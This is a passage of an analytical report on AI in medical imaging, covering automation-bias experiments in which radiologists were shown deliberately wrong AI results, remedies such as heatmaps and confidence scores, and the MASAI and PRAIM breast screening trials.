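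The most important dispute is over when manufacturers should have to produce evidence. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products authorised, strongly supports this, arguing that a trial tests one version at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted.

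That is a good argument for failures that leave a trace, such as a sudden rise in refusals, but a much weaker one for missed disease. As with the FDA's hypothetical heart test, nobody can count false negatives without re-examining patients who tested negative. The 25 patients whom IDx-DR missed in the trial were found only because every participant had a second set of photographs. If the FDA accepts less evidence before sale, it should at least require manufacturers to arrange independent checks on a sample of negative results.

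FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that the FDA may need new legal authority to carry out its ideas for controls after sale, a question the agency's discussion paper deliberately leaves open. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper also doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, and warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

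## Experiments in which readers were shown wrong AI results

Most imaging classifiers, unlike autonomous eye-screening software, leave the final decision to a clinician, who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Researchers test how often clinicians do this by deliberately showing them incorrect results.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with computer-aided detection, software that preceded modern AI and marked suspicious areas on mammograms. When the software failed to mark a cancer, readers using it recognised the cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it.

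### Planted errors in mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides decisions about further tests. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system that did not in fact exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

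| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years' experience on average, still got more than half of their ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can lead to needless tests.

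The radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. Neighbouring categories can lead to the same care, so a wrong rating isn't always a missed cancer. 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. It's hard to know which way this affects the result, though readers who rarely see an error may trust the software more than these radiologists did.

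### Keeping a record, and drawing a box

Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide each time whether the patient needed a CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read unaided in one session. In the other three, they saw a result, "Normal" or "Abnormal", from what they thought was an AI program. The researchers had made this result wrong for 12 patients, labeling four with cancer "Normal" and eight healthy ones "Abnormal".

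The researchers varied two details. They told the radiologists either that the hospital would keep the AI result in the patient's file or that it would delete it. In one session, a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the result was "Abnormal". These are the error rates on the 12 patients with wrong results:

| Session | Cancers missed (4 patients) | Needless CT scans (8 patients) |
|---|---|---|
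| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The main result is convincing even though the experiment was small. The radiologists missed almost none of the four cancers when reading by themselves, but missed between a fifth and a third of them when the screen wrongly showed "Normal". One radiologist realized the cover story was false, so the figures come from the other five, who made 20 readings of these four cancers in each session.

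The evidence for the two remedies is much weaker. Deleting the result cut needless scans by 5.5 percentage points, or about two readings out of 40, and its effect on missed cancers could easily be due to chance. Radiologists missed significantly fewer cancers in the session with boxes. But no box appears on an X-ray that the AI labels normal, so the boxes can't have shown where those cancers were. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other X-rays and left more attention for these. Practice could also explain the result, because the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times.

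Bernstein and colleagues think that radiologists follow a recorded result because disagreeing with it feels legally risky. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so the effect might be larger in practice. Dratsch told RSNA that users who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. The legal explanation complicates this advice, because a radiologist who expects to answer for every disagreement with the software has a reason to agree with it.

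Deleting AI results would be a poor remedy anyway, because hospitals need them to monitor the software.

### Real errors from a commercial product

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real mistakes made by Lunit, a commercial product. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided, then again with the software six weeks later. The software had missed the cancer in 14 mammograms and wrongly marked another 14.

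The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers that the software had missed. Memory of the earlier session is unlikely to explain the drop, since it would normally help readers find more cancers the second time.

Eye tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on 0.44 places a second in these images, compared with 0.47 without the software. That drop is small compared with the fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the software hadn't marked them.

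The result for false alarms was the opposite of what Bernstein and colleagues found. On healthy women whose mammograms the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. This may be because Bernstein's radiologists saw the label "Abnormal" without a score, while Lunit put a score beside each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when unaided. Two did so with the software, which had scored its own marks at 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

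Taib and colleagues want manufacturers to set thresholds so that the software misses fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. But more marks take longer to check. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms without marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

### Two checks that miss the same cancers

The share of cancers that both the AI and the reader miss equals the product of their miss rates only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose 1,000 women have breast cancer, the AI misses 10% of the cancers and readers miss 15%. If the mistakes are independent, the reader misses 15 of the 100 cancers that the AI missed, or 1.5% of all the cancers.

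The correct calculation is:

Share that escapes both = share the AI misses × share of those that the reader also misses

Among the cancers that the AI missed, readers' miss rate can be much higher than their usual 15%. If the AI misses 100 of 1,000 cancers and readers miss 60% of those 100, both miss 60 cancers, or 6% of the total. That is four times the 15 cancers that both would miss at the readers' usual rate.

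There are two reasons for readers and software to miss the same cancers. Some cancers are hard for anyone to see, and readers may also relax when the software finds nothing. The experiment by Taib and colleagues allows a rough separation of the two, using its median sensitivities:

| What the reader does with the 100 cancers the AI missed | Cancers that escape both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Misses 15%, the reader's average rate | 15 |
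| Misses 29%, as the unaided readers did | 29 |
| Misses 61%, as the same readers did with the software | 61 |

Hard cases cause the first increase, and the software's influence on the reader causes the second. The exact split depends on the 14 cancers in that test, but it suggests hospitals should worry about both. A second opinion from somebody who hasn't seen the AI result would remove only the second increase.

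The calculation assumes that a woman goes for further tests if either the AI or the reader finds the cancer. In most hospitals, though, the reader can overrule the software. If readers wrongly dismissed 5% of the 900 cancers that the AI found, another 45 women would go home untreated. Added to the 60 from the original example, that makes 105 missed cancers, more than the 100 that the software would have missed alone.

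### Ignoring the software when it is right

Radiologists often give the software too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of the probability of each disease. The researchers compared the answers with the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing the patient's clinical history improved the participants' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's estimates did not.

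The participants moved their own estimates towards the AI's. They did better when the AI was very confident and worse when it was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the performance of those who were confident.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. A simplified version of their model is:

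Odds after seeing the AI = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^w

Here w is 1 for a radiologist who gives the AI's result its full weight, less than 1 for one who gives it too little, and more than 1 for one with automation bias. In an invented example, a radiologist puts the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The AI's result is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If the result were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 9 to 1, or 90%.

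But suppose the AI mostly reacted to the same shadow the radiologist noticed, so its result should multiply the odds by only 1.2. The correct probability is then 78%. A radiologist who overlooks the overlap but gives the AI half its weight (w = 0.5) multiplies the odds by the square root of three and ends up at 84%, so the AI has made the radiologist overconfident despite being underweighted.

Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting the AI's result would, by itself, only reduce the benefit of using it. Overlooking the overlap between the AI's information and their own can make radiologists less accurate than they would be with no AI at all. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its result. Some breast screening trials divide the reading in related ways. The conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make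 the same errors, which better training might change.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analysed these data and also found that people underweight AI advice. Other studies do find a benefit from AI. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane cites a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

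These results don't contradict the experiments with planted errors. Any reader who gives weight to an AI's results will sometimes make mistakes because of them, even if the reader trusts the AI exactly as much as its accuracy warrants. A fall in accuracy when the AI is wrong therefore shows that it influences readers, but not that they trust it too much. To establish overtrust, researchers also have to measure how much readers' accuracy improves when the AI is right.

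### Which radiologists benefit

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied how the effect of AI assistance varied among 140 radiologists. The study shares several authors and much of its design with Agarwal and colleagues' work, so it isn't independent confirmation. Participants estimated the probability of each disease from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the reference answer. After an adjustment for chance, the half who benefited most from AI improved by an average of 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by an average of 0.36.

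These changes are small compared with unaided errors of about 6 to 14 points. But on the basic question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the unadjusted range was wider, from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not predict which radiologists would benefit from it. Unaided skill didn't reliably predict benefit either. Yu and colleagues found that weaker radiologists seemed to gain more when they measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, but the clear relationship disappeared when they used separate X-rays. Using the same X-rays is misleading because a radiologist who happens to do badly on one will probably do better on a second attempt, with or without AI. Claims that AI helps weaker doctors most should be checked for this mistake.

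Experience may still protect against particular errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, or bulging arteries. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable in both cases. Readers who are less swayed by wrong AI results may also be less swayed by correct ones, which would help explain why experience didn't predict the overall benefit. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that its senior radiologists can use a classifier safely or that its junior ones will gain the most.

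### Two years of use in a hospital system

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans of real patients in a hospital system that introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported. By the second year, they rejected 12%. Some radiologists still rejected half of the reported clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

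The fall could mean that radiologists had learned when the software was right, or that they were checking it less carefully, and agreement rates alone can't show which. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the same period, which is a reason to investigate further. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in patient mortality, which is reassuring, but mortality is an imprecise measure of missed clots.

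### Explanations

Researchers have tested several ways to help readers notice wrong AI results. All the tests below were simulations, so no patient's care depended on the answers. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' hospital study did not compare remedies.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by Pesapane that produced the most encouraging result for explanations. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI ratings, and then with the same ratings plus heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers had shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. When the AI's rating came first, the radiologists followed the wrong ratings in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

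The heatmaps probably account for only part of the improvement. As with Bernstein's boxes, the session with heatmaps came last. The heatmaps may also have exposed the planted errors. If the heatmaps came from the original, unaltered model, a mammogram could have a raised rating next to a heatmap that showed nothing suspicious. When a real classifier makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may support the wrong answer.

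Explanations did not make up for the harm done by a biased AI in a larger 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the cause. About half saw explanations with the AI's predictions. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), an ordinary AI with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points.

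In another online experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was wrong for two of them. Some physicians saw a box around the important area, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, and those who saw comparison images were correct 85.3% of the time. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted advice faster, whether or not it was correct. The boxes seem to have made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot.

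Heatmaps may add little even when the AI is mostly right. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance.

Written explanations from language models raise the same problem. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to receive either no AI advice or advice in one of three formats. HealthManagement's *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning worked best, while a list of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow wrong advice. The list had this effect even though it was the format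 physicians knew best.

Overall, explanations are a weak safeguard. A manufacturer that relies on them should test them on cases the software gets wrong, using the explanations it actually produces for those cases.

### Confidence scores

RSNA lists confidence scores among the possible safeguards, since a reader could then check the doubtful results more carefully. This only works if the software gives lower scores when it is wrong. The experiment with 220 physicians displayed randomly chosen confidence scores between 65% and 94%, so a high score didn't mean the advice was more likely to be right. The experiment therefore can't show how a well-calibrated score would affect physicians.

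The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study had something close to a confidence score, because they saw the AI's probability for each disease. An estimate near 50% indicates uncertainty, yet these were the estimates that made radiologists less accurate.

Hiding doubtful results may be better than labeling them. According to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, researchers are developing ways to predict when an AI is uncertain, so that readers see its output only when it is likely to help. But readers may come to treat a missing result as negative, as some clinicians appear to have done with unflagged stroke scans.

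### Reading the image before seeing the result

Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, and calls this the easiest protection available. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) gives the same advice for trainees, who may otherwise never learn to interpret difficult images themselves.

Pesapane's own experiment gives little support for having radiologists read the mammogram before they see the AI's rating. When radiologists saw the AI's wrong rating first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases. When they had already read the mammogram, they changed their answer towards the wrong rating in 61 of 180. The two figures measure slightly different behaviour, since a radiologist who sees the AI first might have made the same mistake without it. Still, reading first didn't stop radiologists from changing their answers. The 220 physicians also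 looked at each X-ray before the advice appeared, although they didn't have to write down a diagnosis. When the advice was wrong, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

If the software records the first answer, the remedy also lets a hospital count how often the AI corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. For example, if radiologists changed 100 answers after seeing the AI's result and 70 of the changes were improvements, the other 30 would be worth reviewing for a common weakness. However, the remedy adds a step to every scan.

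### Warnings about known limits

The main purpose of a statement of limits is to show readers where a classifier fails, but these experiments hardly tested the effect of doing so. Bernstein's radiologists knew only that the program's AUC was above 0.85, so they had reason to expect mistakes, but they still followed the wrong results. Yu's participants had training and saw examples of the AI's predictions. Readers can't tell from such general information which images to distrust.

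*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* compared an informative tutorial with a reflective one for software that assesses lung nodules. Both groups received a tutorial, so the comparison can't show whether a warning is better than no warning.

A better test would use a limit that has already been measured, such as the lower sensitivity on Philips mammograms that Blum and colleagues found in Switzerland. Researchers could have radiologists read Philips and Siemens images with the software, and show a random half of the radiologists a notice about this limit beside each Philips image. If the notice works, that half should find more of the cancers that the software missed on Philips images.

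The researchers would also have to check that the notice doesn't lead radiologists to ignore correct results on the Siemens images. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that attempts to reduce automation bias can make people discount AI too heavily.

Such an experiment could be small. If a warning cut the share of these cancers that readers missed from 60% to 40%, about 95 independent readings in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Ten radiologists reading ten of these cancers would give 100 readings in each group. The researchers would need somewhat more, because a cancer that is hard for one radiologist to see is usually hard for the others too.

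## Breast screening trials that divide the reading between AI and radiologists

Experiments with planted errors show how software can mislead a reader, but not whether a screening programme that uses it finds more cancers. Researchers in Sweden and Germany have studied that question in more than half a million women. The Swedish and German studies used the software differently and gave radiologists different information before they made their decisions.

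### Double reading in Europe

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which the second reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, or about one more for every 2,300.

Double reading varies between programmes. In Germany, the two radiologists read independently and discuss the case with a head radiologist if either finds it suspicious. In the Skåne region of Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. The programme in Córdoba, Spain, holds no meeting and recalls a woman if either radiologist asks for it, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. Recalling on one opinion should find more cancers but also cause more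 false alarms, so whether AI screening is "better than double reading" depends partly on which kind of double reading the researchers chose.

Double reading also doubles the work on examinations that are nearly all negative, as Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. Meanwhile, programmes are inviting more age groups, and many regions are short of breast radiologists.

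### How the MASAI trial assigned readers

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. After a radiographer took each mammogram, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned it to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The women and radiographers didn't know the assignment, but the radiologists did.

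In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. Lång and colleagues report these figures for the first 39,996 women in that group:

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 (76%) | One | No | 6 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 (16%) | One | Yes | 30 |
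| 10 | 2,875 (7%) | Two | Yes | 208 |
| No score, because the software failed | 306 (1%) | Two | No | 0 |

The manufacturer had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7% scored 10, which reduced the number of second readings. A programme that copies the arrangement should check its own distribution of scores, because the share scoring 10 may be above or below a tenth.

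Radiologists saw the risk score in their worklist and again beside the image. They first read the mammogram without marks, then switched on any marks. Their instructions were to recall any woman whose examination was in roughly the top 1% for risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists always decided whom to recall. They could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists, or recall a woman who had reported a lump even if the software gave her a low score. They often overruled the software. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of women even in the top-risk group.

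Showing the score first goes against the advice that radiologists should form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Lång and colleagues did this on purpose because they expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms if they knew that cancer was rare among the images they were reading, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was common. Since the false-positive rate stayed the same, they argue that harmful automation bias didn't appear. This is weak evidence, because a radiologist who trusts low scores too much will miss cancers, which doesn't raise the false-positive rate. The number of cancers that appear after a negative screening is a much better test.

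### More cancers found with fewer readings

Hernström and colleagues published the screening results for the whole trial, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the final results after two years of follow-up:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
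| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% interval, 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and practically the same number of false alarms. The women were randomly assigned, so differences between them are unlikely to explain these results. The researchers didn't measure the time saved, so the workload figure counts only readings.

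Interval cancers are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due. They tend to be more aggressive, and some were already visible on the earlier mammogram. The MASAI trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it narrowly succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the programme cut its reading by almost half without a large rise in interval cancers, which is still impressive.

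The researchers calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers. With AI, screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so 65 more women in the AI group received a diagnosis. Because the two groups should have started with about the same amount of cancer, the extra diagnoses must, apart from chance, be cancers that ordinary screening would have found in a later round or that would never have caused trouble. Both kinds contribute to the AI group's higher sensitivity, although finding the first kind early may help the patient and finding the second leads to needless treatment.

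The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Hernström and colleagues found 58 more invasive tumours of 20 mm or less in the AI group, and no increase in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. But the biggest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive (100 against 67). The next screening round should help show whether AI mainly brought diagnoses forward. If it did, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the women who had AI-supported reading.

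The exception was invasive lobular cancer, of which radiologists found 31 cases with AI and 40 without. These cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram and are more likely than most to be found between screenings. The difference may be due to chance, so anyone documenting the system's limits should state that there is not enough data to tell whether AI-supported reading misses more of them.

### PRAIM: two radiologists and a safety net

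In Germany's PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every woman's mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software, Vara, tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and displayed the tag in the worklist.

The software had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms. The radiologist first read the mammogram with no marks. The software showed an alert only if they called it normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

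In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably a little too strong, because the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and an examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. The "normal" tags were visible before they chose, so some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software, which had a better zoom and made consensus meetings easier, for the rest. As a result, the control group contained more suspicious mammograms.

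The researchers had to change their analysis plan. They gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, judging by the AI's tag and by which radiologists were reading. This made a big difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% higher |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% higher |
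| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | 16% higher |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% lower |

Some adjustment was clearly necessary, but the finding that AI didn't increase recalls depends on it. The adjustment also can't correct for anything the researchers didn't record, such as a radiologist changing software after noticing something odd on a mammogram. To check for remaining bias, they repeated the analysis with a fake intervention that should have had no effect. The estimated effect was 0.8%, but its 95% interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias more than half the size of the reported gain could have gone undetected.

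PRAIM shows that 110 radiologists could use this software in ordinary work, with mammography machines from five manufacturers. It can't establish how much of the 17.6% difference in cancer detection the AI caused. MASAI is much better evidence of cause, though it tested a different product and a different way of working. PRAIM's first report also came too early to cover interval cancers, and the software's manufacturer updated the AI models three times during the study, so the results are an average over several versions.

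### What a specification of human review contains

"A radiologist reviews the AI's output" would describe both studies, although the radiologists' jobs were very different. A usable specification has to answer at least these questions:

| Question | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads? | One radiologist for scores 1 to 9, two for a score of 10; more than two years' experience needed to read alone | Two radiologists for every woman |
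| When does AI apply? | Random assignment, before anyone reads | Each radiologist chooses, case by case |
| In what order? | Image first, then marks; the second reader follows the first | Two independent readings; an alert appears only after a "normal" reading |
| With what information? | Risk score from the start; the second reader sees the first reader's assessment | "Normal" tag from the start; no access to the AI results through the other reader |
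| Who settles disagreements? | The radiologist can overrule the AI or refer the case to two colleagues | Both readers and a head radiologist |
| What if the AI gives no result? | Ordinary double reading | Both radiologists still read |
| What goes in the log? | Scores, readings, consensus meetings, recalls and diagnoses | Tags; alerts triggered, shown and accepted; reading times; diagnoses |
| When does it stop? | Possible halt if detection falls to 3 cancers per 1,000 women | Live monitoring by the manufacturer; no stated limit |

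A programme should decide which examinations get AI support before anyone can see the result. Otherwise its figures will have the same bias as PRAIM's.

Rules for handling disagreements with the AI are harder to specify when only one person reads. In MASAI, a radiologist reading alone could dismiss a mark on an examination that scored 9 without asking anyone. That may be sensible, since most marks are false alarms, but the specification should list the scores for which it is allowed.

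PRAIM's log is a good model because it separately records which alerts the software triggered, which ones radiologists saw, and which ones they accepted. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the alerts they saw. Follow-up can show how many of the women with rejected alerts turned out to have cancer, and so whether radiologists reject too many alerts. A log should also record the software version and threshold.

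MASAI's stopping rule would be far too lax for routine use. Ordinary screening in the region found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. At the rule's threshold of 3 per 1,000, screening would have found roughly 80 fewer cancers in the AI group by the time of the safety analysis. The researchers did have an earlier warning sign, because they monitored the recall rate throughout to make sure it didn't drop below its usual level.

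Tracking the share of examinations at each risk score would reveal some problems even sooner. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a live test of Google's software at 12 British sites, where the data differed enough from earlier data that the threshold had to be reset. The test didn't affect any patient's care, so the unsuitable threshold did no harm.

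A programme can't simply switch the software off if it has already given up the radiologists it would need for double reading. If MASAI's AI group had returned to double reading, it would have needed about 79% more readings. The specification should name who would do this extra work.

### Should AI clear low-risk mammograms alone?

Autonomous eye-screening software already gives results that no clinician checks against the image. The equivalent in breast screening would be to let AI clear the lowest-risk mammograms and have radiologists read only the rest.

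Leaving low-risk mammograms unread could save radiologists a lot of time. In MASAI's safety analysis, radiologists read about 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 for each cancer they found, which would take about 100 hours at the rate of 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Reading low-risk mammograms also leads to false alarms. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal, the reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%, and the gain in cancers found would have dropped only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

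The Spanish AITIC trial tested the idea prospectively. According to its abstract, reproduced on cancer.fr, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose by 15.2%. However, recalls rose by 14.8%, and the trial failed to show that its recall rate was acceptably close to the rate with ordinary reading. The increase in recalls came from two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast from several X-rays, recalls and cancer detection both stayed about the same.

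Other studies also suggest that AI would miss few cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval, 93% to 104%). Yao and Chae discuss a Norwegian study of past tomosynthesis scans, in which letting AI clear low-risk scans would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

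But these counts mostly depend on radiologists having found the cancers. In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 normal-tagged mammograms, compared with 0.23 in the control group. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Switching software for odd-looking cases could also explain the gap, as could chance, since there were only 45 cancers in total. But if the tag did make radiologists less careful, the 20 cancers they found underestimate how many the software missed.

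Six cancers among about 40,000 women would correspond to 150 in a programme that screens a million, with a plausible range of roughly 55 to 330. If nobody reads those mammograms, the cancers will appear as interval cancers or be found at the next screening, and the programme may not notice a fault for two years.

A different X-ray machine could be enough to cause a fault. If the classifier that Blum and colleagues tested in Switzerland used a single threshold for all machines, it would clear far more images from Philips machines than from Siemens ones, including some with cancer, and no radiologist would see the cleared images.

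If AI cleared images automatically, somebody would still have to act on symptoms, such as a lump, when the image score is low. In MASAI, among examinations read by only one radiologist, 114 of the 440 recalls were for symptoms that women had reported.

Screening bodies are more cautious than some researchers. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest AI support for double reading but advise against replacing double reading with one radiologist and AI. The Commission rates the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low. It has no separate recommendation on letting AI clear mammograms without a radiologist reading them, but accepting that would be odd given its advice against relying on one radiologist and AI.

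Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* reports that new Italian guidelines from ten scientific societies suggest using AI to decide which mammograms need one reader and which need two, but advise against replacing the second reader with AI. These recommendations are compatible because sorting by risk still gives the most suspicious mammograms two radiologists, even though most women in MASAI's AI group had only one reader.

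In a manufacturer-sponsored report by AuntMinnieEurope, PRAIM co-author Alexander Katalinic said the evidence from PRAIM and MASAI justifies giving up human double reading when AI is used. The *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also says AI-supported reading has a future, but notes that MASAI's fall in interval cancers wasn't significant.

The MASAI trial is good evidence for having one radiologist read low-risk mammograms, and the Commission's advice looks too cautious for programmes like Sweden's. The case for having no radiologist read them is weaker. The interval cancer rate among women whose mammograms no radiologist read would settle that question.

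A programme that goes ahead anyway should have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images. Based on MASAI's figures, a 5% sample of the cleared images from a million women would include about 38,000 mammograms, with seven or eight cancers that a radiologist would find. That would be enough to reveal a serious failure but too few to detect a small decline.

### Women and machines the trials did not cover

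MASAI used one version of one AI product on one model of GE mammography machine. Radiologists at a single centre did all the reading, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience. The trial recorded no data on race or ethnicity. Screening found cancer in none of the 113 women with a moderate hereditary risk of breast cancer and in 18 of the 2,173 with a history of the disease. These numbers are too small to show whether the arrangement is safe for either group.

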